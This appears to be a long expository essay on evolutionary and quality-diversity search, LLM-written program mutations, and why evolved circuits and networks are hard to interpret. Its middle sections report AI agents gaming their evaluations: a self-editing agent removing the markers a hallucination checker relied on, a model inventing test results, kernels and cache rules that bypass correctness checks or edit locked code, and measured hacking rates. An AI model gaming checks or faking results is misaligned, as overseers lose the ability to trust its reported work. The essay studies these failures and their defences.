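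This procedure found a safe agent that performed well in every population, and took far less computation than restarting the evolution. But the researchers used the hidden safety score to recognise tampering. Outside a gridworld, a person or a separate check would have to do this, and the procedure assumes that someone has already discovered the cheat. If every agent in the population tampers, as with NSLC and the generic descriptor, the procedure goes through the whole list and returns nothing.

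### What the descriptor leaves out

MAP-Elites separates only the behaviours that its descriptor measures. Within each cell, it keeps only the candidate with the highest score. The robot in an earlier example hid under a shelf, where the overhead camera recorded its distance from the lamp as zero. If it got there by driving forwards with few turns, it would belong in the same cell as candidate 3. Its false score of 100 would beat candidate 3's 70, so the search would discard candidate 3, which really had approached the lamp.

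Adding the robot's final position to the descriptor would put the shelf and the lamp in different cells, but only if the position came from something other than the faulty camera. The designer would also have to think of adding it, or be lucky. In the tomato world, counting watered plants and visited squares separates an agent that works from one that stands still, but the researchers chose those two numbers knowing about the tampering square. Cully and colleagues recorded foot contact to get a variety of gaits, and by luck this created a cell that only a very strange gait, such as walking on the elbows, could fill.

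Lehman and Stanley varied the descriptor in their hard maze and found that its level of detail mattered less than which behaviours it merged. When they recorded a robot's position 200 times during the run, giving 400 numbers, novelty search did as well as before. When they divided the maze into only 16 squares, it still solved the maze but took about three times as many evaluations. When they used the distance from the goal as the descriptor, it succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs. Robots in quite different parts of the maze have the same descriptor if they are equally far from the goal, so the search can't distinguish one that has found the right route from the others.

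The choice of descriptor matters less for some purposes. Cully and colleagues tried several other descriptors for their walking robot, including six measurements picked at random from a list of 63, and the simulated robot recovered from damage about as well as it had with the original. It only needed enough different gaits to find one that worked. But someone who wants to know whether a particular unintended behaviour exists needs a descriptor that distinguishes that behaviour from others.

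### Letting people or models judge what is new

When nobody can list in advance which differences between behaviours matter, a person can point them out during the search. Mattson and Brown (2023), in *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors*, did this for simulated swarms of simple robots. In their system, a person judges how similar different swarm behaviours are. The system learns a descriptor partly from these judgments and uses it for novelty search. This method found a richer set of behaviours than earlier methods on two kinds of robot.

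Behaviours are harder to survey in swarms that mix different kinds of robot. *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots* (2023) reports that novelty search with human feedback outperformed random search by 38.8% and fully automatic discovery by 91.4%. If both percentages compare numbers of distinct behaviours, the automatic method found about a quarter fewer than random search did. The proposed explanation is that novelty search keeps selecting random movement, which produces a different descriptor each time but looks incoherent to a person. The unenclosed maze had a similar problem because there were endless new places to stop outside the walls.

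Later work has tried to remove the need for a person. Mattson and Brown (2025), in *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning*, had a neural network learn the descriptor from the swarm behaviours alone. In simulation, the learned descriptor represented the possible behaviours more accurately than hand-made ones. They also adjusted their simulator to match real robots, and could then run the discovered behaviours on a physical swarm.

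Another approach borrows the descriptor from a foundation model, a large neural network trained on a broad range of data. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, applied this to artificial life, where simple rules can produce patterns that move, grow or flock. They mostly used CLIP, a model trained on pictures and text from the internet, which turns an image into a list of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. Their system can search in three ways:

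- for a simulation whose images match a written description;
- for one that keeps producing images unlike its own earlier ones;
- for a set of simulations in which each looks as different as possible from the one most like it.

The third search is close to novelty search with k set to 1 and CLIP embeddings as the descriptor. It found flocking patterns and cell-like forms that the researchers had not seen before. A follow-up, *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), uses a second model to propose each new target.

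Kumar and colleagues use CLIP as a stand-in for a human observer, which saves the researcher from choosing measurements by hand. The search still depends on what the descriptor contains. CLIP works from still images of the simulation, so two simulations that look alike in the sampled images count as the same, even if different processes produced them.

A language model can also judge directly whether something is new. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) used one model to invent tasks for another. Here the archive holds tasks instead of controllers, and the model under test stays fixed. The first model is given a sample of earlier tasks and writes a new one, with code or a model to mark the answers. It then decides whether the new task is "interestingly new" compared with the most similar tasks in the archive. If so, the second model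 attempts the task several times, and the system records consistent results as a capability or a failure. *QD-Rec* (2026) uses a similar comparison with the nearest neighbours in an archive of recommendations for users.

In the main experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o played both parts. In 5,000 rounds, it accepted 1,330 tasks, at about 10 cents per task. These fell into 25 groups, from logic puzzles to legal texts. Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic marks largely agreed with the reviewers' marks, with an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. The automatic marker was slightly too generous, and less reliable on tasks that people found very difficult.

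The examples that Lu and colleagues present as surprising are open to dispute. In one, GPT-4o had to reverse the words of a sentence about a fox and a dog, capitalise each word, and then replace "dog" with "cat". It left the dog in, and Lu and colleagues count this as a failure to follow simple instructions. But after the second step the sentence contains "Dog", with a capital letter, so a program that followed the steps literally would give the same answer. In another, GPT-4o described a solid from three views, and they credit it with surprisingly good spatial reasoning. But the front view, read literally, is 7 units tall and the side view is 5, so no object fits both.

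The reviewers judged whether tasks were valid, how hard they were and whether the answers were correct, but not whether the tasks were new or interesting. The survey therefore did not test the filter that decides which tasks enter the archive. After 5,000 rounds, about 20% of proposed tasks still passed this filter. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4o had more abilities to discover, but a filter that accepted minor variations would produce the same figure. Asking people to compare accepted tasks with their nearest neighbours, much as Mattson and Brown asked about swarms in 2023, would help distinguish these explanations.

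## What changes when language models write the mutations

When Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o invent new tasks, the agent under test stayed fixed. A language model can also rewrite the candidates themselves, in place of the random mutations in the searches described so far. The genome is then the text of a program. The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, whose user provides a description of the problem, a simple first program and an evaluation function. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, divide the loop that AlphaEvolve and its open-source imitators share into five steps:

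1. Pick one or more parent programs, favouring those with high scores.
2. Write a prompt that contains the parent's code, the problem and instructions for improving the code.
3. Send the prompt to a language model, which returns an edit.
4. Run the edited program and score it.
5. Store the program and its score, ready for the next round.

This is evolutionary search because it keeps a population of programs and uses scores to choose which ones become parents. A plain iterative agent keeps revising a single version of its work, with the score as feedback. Both can hack a reward, and reports of hacking don't always make clear which kind of system they describe.

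Random mutation changes code without regard to what the code does. A language model reads the code, sometimes along with the results of earlier runs, so it can make several changes at once that work only in combination. In the earlier example, blind mutation needed about a million births to find a loophole that takes two simultaneous changes. A language model that made both changes in one out of 500 edits (an invented figure) would need only about 500 edits. Language-model searches are usually much shorter than older evolutionary runs because each edit costs money, but they can still find such loopholes.

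In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve over three months. One reported a hack in which AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and "updated the meaning of length". For this to work, a program has to define the new type, change how it reports its length, and return it where the evaluator expects an ordinary list. None of these changes would raise the score alone. Other programs returned an unexpected type of data that made the evaluation function give a high score.

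### The agent that removed its markers

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used evolutionary search on coding agents that edit their own code. Each agent consists of a fixed language model and a harness, the code that supplies the model's prompts, tools and working routine. A parent agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its harness. Every new agent that can still edit code joins an archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring are the most likely to be chosen as parents, but every agent in the archive has some chance. After 80 edits, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, compared with 20% for the first agent.

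In a separate run, the researchers tried to stop the agents from inventing test results. When its prompt grew very long, the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote what looked like a software test and a passing result without running anything. To detect this, the harness added special markers to the log whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, it had imitated a tool call. An agent could score up to 1 for avoiding such imitations, and up to 2 if the model also used tools every time it was called.

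The run made 150 edits. Agent 96 scored 1.67 by making real progress. Its ancestors had improved the logging and then added ways to handle imitations, such as deleting a claimed tool call from the output when the tool had not run. Agent 114 got the maximum score of 2 after two edits to the original harness. It had stopped writing the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. Without them, the checker found no imitations, but the model could still invent results.

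A comment in the edit that did this describes the change as a switch to a "structured format", as a programmer might when tidying up. We can't tell from the code whether the model was trying to defeat the checker, but selection would favour the edit either way. Agent 96 survived only because the archive also keeps weaker agents.

The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agents, so agent 114 defeated a check that it could not read. Zhang and colleagues report that hacking was more frequent when the functions were visible, but give no figures. Agent 114's hack was possible only because the code that wrote the markers was in its own harness, where the agent could edit it.

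### Fast kernels and a full cache

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to speed up kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on graphics chips. The company claimed its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than plain PyTorch, a standard software library. Outsiders could not reproduce this. According to *Sakana walks back claims*, a news report reposted by Kowatek, one user measured a threefold slowdown, and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI traced the problem to a bug in the code.

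Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the exploit let the system avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases", so a kernel could be very fast without producing the right answer. The company has since published a new version, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, with a stricter benchmark and language models that screen out incorrect kernels. Its abstract still claims faster kernels than PyTorch's for practical applications, but no longer gives the 10-100× figure.

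Sakana gave few details of its exploit, but *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) documents two hacks, including the exact characters that changed. When a language model processes a long text, it stores intermediate results for every token in a cache, which can take up more memory than the model itself. To find a rule for discarding most of the cache with as little loss of accuracy as possible, the researchers used OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve that maintains several separate populations.

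In two of four runs, the best rule scored 95.6 on a test of long-text reading while supposedly discarding 88% of the cache, compared with 95.7 for the full cache. The researchers found this suspicious and discovered that both rules kept everything. The original program put the k most important positions at the end of a list and returned the last k items. An edit had removed the instruction to take only the last k, so the program returned the whole list, and the evaluator didn't count the items. With the instruction restored, the two rules scored 68.2 and 27.0. The best rule from the researchers' other searches scored 84.6.

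This hack deleted only a few characters, a change that a blind mutation could have made or a programmer could have missed. The second hack made the same deletion in selection code that the researchers had marked as outside the part of the file the model should edit. By edit 1,073 of that 1,500-edit run, the search had found a good rule that scored 90.7 and actually discarded tokens. By edit 1,264, another line of descent had rewritten the marked code and scored 95.6 by keeping the whole cache, and the search replaced the good rule with this one.

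The researchers had assumed that OpenEvolve would enforce the markings, but it treated them as comments and accepted edits anywhere in the file. Its standard prompt for the language model also had no instruction to leave any part unchanged.

### How often the score and the real result part ways

These cases don't show how common hacking is. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, gives rates from thousands of attempts by three leading models in five configurations. The agents could see a public set of evaluations, the proxy, while the researchers held back a separate set of real tasks. An attempt counted as a hack if it improved the proxy without improving the real tasks. By this measure, 73.8% of attempts to speed up kernels were hacks, as were 46.8% of attempts to improve algorithms on another benchmark.

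The share of hacks rose from 26.4% after 10 steps of optimisation to 57.8% after 100. If every step had carried the same independent chance of a lasting hack, the share would have reached about 95% after 100 steps. The slower rise suggests that some tasks are much easier to hack than others, or that some attempts that first gain by hacking later make a real improvement.

The definition of a hack is broad enough to cover both a program that skips its correctness check and one that is legitimately tuned to the public examples but works less well elsewhere. The abstract calls the systems iterative but doesn't say whether any of the five configurations keeps a population, so these rates may not apply to evolutionary search.

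Agents hack even without evolutionary search. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) cites a finding that OpenAI's o3 model hacked in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks.

Selecting agents by a numerical grade can make them hack less. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a search that rewrites an agent's harness and uses such a grade to select among the results. The designers tried to limit hacking by separating the score that an agent works towards during a task from the grade that decides whether the agent survives. They then tested successive agents on 38 combinations of kernel and training context not used in selection. The hacking rate fell from earlier to later agents, though the grade had never measured hacking. A human-designed agent, tested in the same way, hacked in 39% of cases. The study followed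 only one lineage, and it's unclear which rewrites caused the fall.

### What the defences achieve

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, written for AlphaEvolve's customers, recommends that users check that code outside the editable region hasn't changed, put the scoring code in a file the language model can't see, and test the winning programs on data the search never used. It also suggests banning commands that give access to the operating system, and distrusting any program that finishes within microseconds, since it has probably stored the answer. The guide doesn't report how well these defences work.

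Locking code works only if the software enforces the lock. Poudel and colleagues propose a change of about ten lines that would make OpenEvolve reject edits outside the marked region. They also made their evaluator count the retained tokens and reject any rule that kept the wrong number. This check matters more, because the first of the two hacks was in code that the model had permission to edit. AlphaEvolve already prevents candidates from modifying the evaluation function, but that would not have stopped the redefined list, which gave the unmodified function a false length.

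Held-out tasks can reveal hacking, though they don't prevent it. Results on such tasks supported the main result of Zhang and colleagues. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of the tasks in Polyglot, a programming benchmark not used in its evolution, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. The gain was smaller for the agent evolved on Polyglot and tested on SWE-bench, which scored 24.5% compared with the original agent's 20.0%. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used held-out tasks to test plain iterative agents. Each agent revised a single harness while it could see its results on 160 tasks. The researchers then froze the harness and scored it on 448 others. The best model raised the score from 29.7 to 46.3. Models often found a good harness early and then made it worse in later rounds.

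Held-out tasks don't help if the same faulty code scores them. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which programs planned how to send data between cloud servers as cheaply as possible. The simulator calculated each plan's cost from price data submitted by the program, so false prices could reduce the calculated cost to a fraction of the true cost. Running the plan again gave the same low cost. The researchers discovered the false prices only by comparing the submitted network with the real one.

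Bäuerle's team built an interface for AlphaEvolve with a critique agent meant to catch loopholes before a run begins. The agent is a language model whose prompt lists patterns that have led to hacks before. They judge it effective against common hacks but give no rates, and new hacks still appeared often during runs. Users typically ran a short experiment, saw how the search exploited the evaluation function, corrected the function, and started again.

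A second agent can also inspect each candidate during the run. In Vesper, Ishibashi and colleagues' system, it reads the code of every program that passes evaluation and keeps suspected hacks out of the parent pool. They tested Vesper on the problem of fitting 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best human answer is 2.6340. Each row of the table gives the best valid result from two runs, in which the search either could or could not consult a database of its past attempts.

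| Model writing the programs | Database of past attempts | Best with second agent | Best without | Programs flagged as hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | no | 2.63599 | 2.63599 | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | yes | 2.63110 | 2.63599 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | no | 2.62721 | 2.63586 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | yes | 2.61232 | 2.63598 | 0% |

In the table, adding the second agent to the stronger model gave equal results in one comparison and worse results in the other, although Ishibashi and colleagues write that it improved the search. With the weaker model, which produced no flagged hacks, the second agent only used up tokens that could have gone toward more programs.

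It did make the reported scores believable. Without it, the stronger model's runs reported sums of more than ten billion, and the researchers had to throw out every score above 3. That was easy because such sums are obviously impossible, but a cutoff would not have caught the cache rules' false score of 95.6, which was just below the score of the full cache. The percentages in the last column are the second agent's verdicts, so they include any mistakes it made.

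Asking an agent to review its own work has had mixed results. In the workshop study *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, agents paused to criticise their work, either at random moments or after a large jump in the proxy score. In some cases this cut the hacking rate on kernels by 17 to 19 percentage points. Even a 19-point cut from the average rate of 73.8% would leave more than half of the attempts as hacks. On the algorithm benchmark, the reviews did not consistently reduce hacking, and in some settings agents hacked more with them than without them.

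### Whether selection or the model finds the hacks

Evolution may add little if the language model can produce similar results without it. Researchers usually test this by comparing an evolutionary search with independent sampling, in which the model writes each program from the task description alone. Oved and colleagues point out that such comparisons are unfair because they normally allow both methods the same number of programs. An evolutionary prompt contains the parent's code and part of the archive, so each new program used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens in their data, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample. With the same number of tokens, sampling gets about six times as many attempts.

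They replayed the logs of 600 runs, covering three evolutionary methods and five tasks, and compared them with 8,000 independent attempts per task. They removed scoring exploits from both. The table shows how much better the evolutionary methods did than the independent attempts at equal token cost, first with GPT-5 mini and then with a second model, either Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | Second model |
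|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem (spreading points so that no three form a small triangle) | 23% to 28% | 17% to 26% (Haiku) |
| Circle packing | 1% to 4% | 1% to 7% (Haiku) |
| Scheduling database transactions | 2% to 4% | 15% to 25% (Gemini) |
| Sending data between cloud servers | −1% to 5% | 53% to 59% (Gemini) |
| Scheduling requests to a language model | under 1% | 6% to 15% (Gemini) |

With GPT-5 mini, evolution beat sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task. This is the paper's headline result, but it doesn't hold for Gemini, where evolution was clearly better on the same three systems tasks. The comparison also somewhat favours sampling, because the evolutionary runs were still improving when the pool of samples ran out, whereas sampling had mostly levelled off.

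On transaction scheduling, one evolutionary method at first scored five times as high as sampling, but its winning program scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, which the scorer accepted. Once the researchers excluded such programs, the advantage fell to 2%. Only 3 of 120 runs ended with a best program that used this exploit, but in the worst of them the 69 best distinct programs all used it, and more than a third of all candidates had the exploit's score. On scheduling requests to a language model, the best program in 22 of 120 runs failed a basic check of whether it had done the job, and the scorer accepted some programs that served only 2% of the requests.

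The 69 programs show that selection spreads an exploit here just as it does in blind evolution, but most of the evidence suggests that the first copy comes from the language model. Under the same selection rules, one of Vesper's two models produced hacks and the other apparently produced none, though each had only a few runs. The o3 model hacked without a population. If independent samples are nearly as good as evolved programs, as they were with GPT-5 mini, the model must be able to write most of those programs without selection.

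But Oved and colleagues compared scores after removing the exploits, and don't report how many exploits the independent samples contained. Counting the exploits from evolutionary search and from independent sampling, with the same number of tokens for each, would be a direct test. Some hacks may depend on a parent that already contains part of the hack, as agent 114's did if the first of its two edits enabled the second.

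Dropping evolution would not remove the problem, because someone who draws 8,000 independent programs and keeps the highest-scoring one is also selecting. If even one of those programs schedules only 3 of 300 transactions and the scorer accepts it, they will keep that program.

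## Why evolved controllers are hard to interpret

Most evolved controllers are neural networks or circuits that nobody wrote, and explaining how one works can take longer than evolving it did. When a language model writes the candidates, a person can at least read the code to find out how a hack works.

An engineer makes a design understandable because otherwise she could not complete it. She divides the system into parts that she can understand separately, restricts how the parts affect each other, and ignores details such as the exact voltage inside a logic gate (Thompson, 1996, *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*). Evolutionary search needs none of these simplifications. Two controllers that behave identically get the same score, even if only one of them is divided into clear parts. A mutation that gives one component two functions, or that relies on an accidental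 property of the hardware, will spread if it raises the score.

### The circuit that told two tones apart

Adrian Thompson wanted to know what evolution would build without an engineer's restrictions. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip of small cells whose functions and connections a computer can change by rewriting the chip's memory. The circuit evolved on it had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

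Telling the two tones apart is easy with a clock or a few external components, but Thompson provided neither. Each cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), whereas the tones repeat every 1,000,000 and 100,000 nanoseconds. Many people told him the task would be impossible.

The search could use a 10-by-10-cell corner of the chip. A genome of 1,800 bits, 18 for each cell, set what each cell computed and which neighbours it took input from. The computer loaded each of the 50 candidates onto the real chip and fed it ten half-second bursts of the two tones in random order. The fitness function rewarded a large difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. By generation 3,500 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, apart from rare spikes that disappeared by about generation 4,100. Thompson stopped at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks.

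He then tried to find out which cells mattered. Tracing the connections backwards from the output eliminated about half of them. Next, a program picked cells at random, fixed each one's output at a constant value, and left it fixed if the score did not drop. Only 32 cells were needed. But several of these had no connection through which they could influence the output, and the circuit still got worse when he fixed them. For some, the damage was slight, such as a stray pulse or a short delay. Fixing one particular cell severely disrupted the circuit, although no other cell used its result. (Two signals between other cells did pass through it.)

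Testing cells one at a time was also misleading. In one corner, holding any single cell constant lowered the score too little to measure, but holding all of them constant noticeably harmed performance. Thompson had to watch the oscilloscope for minutes at a time to catch an occasional spike.

The circuit worked perfectly across the range of about ten degrees it had experienced during evolution, though retellings often say that it worked only at laboratory temperature. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the windows, the boundary between "high" and "low" tones shifted and the output began to flicker for one of them.

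The circuit also depended on the particular piece of silicon it evolved on. When Thompson moved it to a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population was almost perfect there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The circuit also did worse on another chip of the same type, which is a kind of reality gap between supposedly identical hardware.

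### How far the analysis got

Thompson and Paul Layzell published a detailed analysis of the circuit in 1999. They first drew it as a logic diagram with three main parts, treating the cells as ordinary logic gates. The diagram contained loops that a digital designer would forbid, but it showed that whenever the input was high, the loops in the first two parts were broken and those parts became static within 20 nanoseconds. The third part, which held the output steady, was also inactive.

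The circuit's output changed only after the input fell at the end of a pulse. Within 200 nanoseconds, the circuit had responded correctly to the pulse's length, which was about 500 microseconds for the low tone and 50 for the high one. Every part of the circuit that could be observed was inactive during the pulse, so it was unclear how the circuit had measured the length.

They looked for hidden activity in several ways. Power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They saw no activity when they routed internal signals to the outside of the chip, though doing this sometimes altered the circuit's behaviour or stopped it working. They also used two cells to build a detector for extremely short pulses, and it caught none. The circuit did not work in a simulation or when they rebuilt it from separate chips.

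Thompson and Layzell also traced the evolutionary run back to the first ancestor that responded to the tone's frequency. Its logic diagram was identical to that of its immediate predecessor, which did not respond. The mutations had changed only details such as the source of an input that a cell ignored. The timing therefore had to come from something that a logic diagram leaves out. The two researchers guessed that a tiny unintended capacitance was slowly charging or discharging during the pulse, but could not confirm it.

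They could explain what happened after the pulse ended. The first part of the circuit began to oscillate, and its first 100 nanoseconds of oscillation depended on the pulse's length. The other two parts turned this difference into a steady output, and did the same in simulation. The exact delays between the parts were crucial. The mysterious unconnected cells all lay on or beside the paths of these signals, and changing the delays in the simulation had a similar effect to interfering with those cells.

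Even this incomplete explanation helped Thompson and Layzell judge whether the tone circuit would keep working. A circuit with loops can run normally for a long time and then suddenly change its behaviour, which a five-second fitness test would be unlikely to reveal. But the tone circuit returned to the same logic state in every cycle of the input, so they judged such a failure highly unlikely.

### A radio instead of an oscillator

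Layzell had similar trouble explaining circuits made from only ten transistors. *The Evolved Radio* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal by itself. The transistors plugged into a board of programmable switches, and the target was 25,000 cycles per second without capacitors, which normally provide the timing.

Transistors connected at random rarely oscillate, so Layzell overcame this bootstrap problem by also rewarding the strength of the output signal, even if it was only noise. Ten of the 20 runs then produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency.

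Some other circuits scored well without oscillating. They picked up radio signals from nearby computers and amplified them, using the circuit board's copper tracks, connected to an open switch, as an aerial. The signals were steady enough to earn a high score because the evaluator sampled the output for only two milliseconds. A diagram of the ten transistors would not explain the output, because it would leave out the aerial and the computers.

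The successful oscillators were also hard to explain. Replacing transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%, and a simulation that included the expected stray capacitances did not oscillate. Some circuits stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. When Layzell reloaded such a circuit, it worked whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order.

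Layzell could explain why some of his earlier circuits had worked only while an oscilloscope was connected. The oscilloscope gave the current a path to ground, and when he added it to the simulation as a resistor, the simulated circuit worked.

A software solution can also depend on something outside the candidate. Lehman and colleagues report that Babak Hodjat and Hormoz Shahrzad evolved sets of rules for a multiplexer, which passes on whichever of its inputs a control signal selects. One solution seemed to have too few rules to do the job, so they suspected a bug in the scoring and tested the solution on every possible case. It passed them all because it relied on the fixed order in which the program running the rules evaluated them.

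Rules can take less space when later ones overwrite earlier ones. In an invented example with inputs a and b and a control signal s, a person might write "if s is 0, output a" and "if s is 1, output b". With overwriting, "output a" followed by "if s is 1, output b" gives the same results with one condition fewer. The first rule looks wrong by itself because it ignores s. Anyone who knows the order of the rules can still explain the whole solution, whereas Thompson and Layzell knew of no rule that would complete their explanation.

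### Fourteen simulated neurons

In a simulation, a researcher can record every value and repeat any trial exactly, but even a small network may be hard to explain. In 2003, Randall Beer published one of the most thorough analyses of an evolved network. His simulated agent could move only left and right, and it had to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. Seven sensory neurons received signals from rays that detected the object, five interconnected neurons processed these signals, and two motor neurons moved the agent.

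The state y of each neuron changed according to

τ × dy/dt = −y + (weighted signals from other neurons) + (sensory input)

Here dy/dt is how fast the state is changing, and τ sets how slowly the neuron reacts. A neuron's state therefore depends on the network's recent activity as well as on what the agent senses now.

Beer first studied the agent's behaviour, as a psychologist might study an animal's. The agent centred itself under the falling object, scanned it by moving from side to side, and then either settled beneath it or moved away. Beer changed the object's shape during the fall to find out when the agent became committed to one response. He found that this happened gradually, through the scanning, rather than at a single moment.

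He then analysed the agent mathematically at three levels: the whole system of brain, body and environment, the interaction between agent and object, and the properties of the neurons. The network's weights are enough to work out how the agent would move if an object stayed at a fixed position relative to it. In a trial, though, the object keeps falling and the agent's own movements change what its sensors detect. The neurons are still reacting to one input when the next arrives. Whether the agent catches a circle depends on the whole sequence of inputs and reactions, so the same weights in a faster body could produce a different result.

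An evolved network would be just as hard to interpret if a person had chosen the same weights or gradient training had found them, so the difficulty doesn't come from evolution.

### Rewarding fewer connections, or evolving short programs

Selection does not reward separable parts, but a designer can change what it rewards. In 2013, Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson did this with networks that had to recognise patterns on the left and right halves of an eight-pixel artificial retina and combine the two answers. Selection rewarded only correct answers in some runs and also favoured lower connection costs in others.

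The networks that evolved with a connection cost were significantly more modular, meaning that their neurons formed groups with many connections inside each group and few between groups. They also adapted faster to new tasks. The connection cost may favour modularity because modular networks can need fewer connections. Connecting all eight pixels to four neurons takes 32 connections, but connecting each half of the retina to its own pair of neurons takes 16. If the two halves can be judged separately, the extra 16 connections add to the connection cost without improving performance.

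This result concerns how the network is wired, and the inside of a module can still be hard to understand. The retina task also divides naturally into left and right, but not every task has such a natural division. In Beer's agent, for example, sensing and moving were parts of the same process.

The choice of encoding can also make evolved controllers easier to read. In 2018, Dennis Wilson and colleagues evolved programs that played Atari games from the pixels on the screen. Each program was a graph of simple mathematical and image-processing functions. Many were competitive with leading methods of the time but small enough for the researchers to work out their strategies. In Kung-Fu Master, for instance, one program relied on a simple routine of crouching and attacking. Functions with no path to the output never run, so a reader can safely delete them, unlike Thompson's unconnected cells.

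### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that evolution can produce better organised networks than gradient training does. Its evolved examples came from Picbreeder, a website where users bred pictures by choosing one or more of 15 images as parents for a new set of variations. They could also continue from pictures that others had published. Users had no fixed target and followed whatever they found interesting.

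A small neural network drew each picture one pixel at a time, taking the pixel's position and returning its colour. Colouring each pixel according to the activity of any one neuron inside the network gives a picture of what that neuron does.

Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved networks for pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple into a standard layered form that performed exactly the same calculation. For each picture, they then trained a network with the same layered structure, starting from random weights, to reproduce it by gradient descent. The reproduced pictures looked the same as the originals, but the networks worked differently internally. The evolved skull network's internal patterns were symmetrical from an early layer onwards, and some of its neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes or mouth. The trained skull network's patterns were irregular and became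 symmetrical only at the output.

Changing one weight at a time also revealed the difference. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the skull's mouth or close one of its eyes, while changing one in the trained network distorted the picture in ways that had no obvious meaning. In the evolved apple network, changing one weight swung the stem from side to side without altering the rest of the apple.

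A simpler example, adapted from one in a follow-up paper, shows how networks with the same output can differ in this way. Let r(x) equal x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Both of these formulas give the absolute value of x, a symmetrical V shape, when all their weights are 1:

- k × [r(x) + r(−x)]
- a × r(x) + b × r(−x)

Changing k changes the steepness of both sides of the V, so the first formula represents the symmetry in one place, whereas changing a in the second formula alters only the right side. A score based on the output can't distinguish the two formulas, but someone trying to understand or modify them would prefer the first.

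Kumar and colleagues call tidy organisation "unified" and "factored", and messy organisation "fractured" and "entangled". They considered whether the trained networks only looked messy because the researchers were examining individual neurons instead of combinations of them. When they changed the weights in random directions, which avoids this problem, the evolved skull still varied in meaningful ways and the trained one still became distorted. Giving the trained networks a more common type of neuron did not make them tidier either.

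The comparison covers only three pictures, chosen from the thousands that Picbreeder users discovered. The researchers judged organisation mostly by eye, although they published the results of changing every weight. None of the networks controlled an agent. They had no memory or body, so a researcher could see everything a neuron did in one picture, which isn't possible with Beer's agent.

The two methods differed in ways besides the use of evolution. Picbreeder's networks started small and grew, people chose the parents, and symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before the skull did. The trained network started at full size and was trained directly on the finished picture. A 2011 experiment by Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley helps separate these factors. They ran Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm without human users and selected networks for matching Picbreeder pictures. The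 resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues therefore suspect that searching for a fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient training.

Later work supports parts of this account and qualifies others. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated Picbreeder with vision-language models choosing the pictures. The resulting network that drew a skull was much less fractured than the gradient-trained one, but no weight neatly controlled the eyes or mouth. The evidence comes from one rather crude skull, but it suggests that Picbreeder's human users may have contributed something that the models did not.

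Do, Shah and colleagues found that gradient training can also produce partly organised networks (*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, 2026). They kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network, randomised the weights of its connections and retrained it. Some of its neurons became symmetrical, but it never became as organised as the original. They got a similar effect by training a dense network, then repeatedly removing neurons that duplicated others and retraining the rest. This reduced the network from 5,477 weights to 343. Other ways of removing the same number of weights did not work, and the number of layers had to be right for each picture. Kumar and colleagues had also tried gradient training on the original sparse wiring before converting it to layers, but the network failed to draw the skull in all three attempts.

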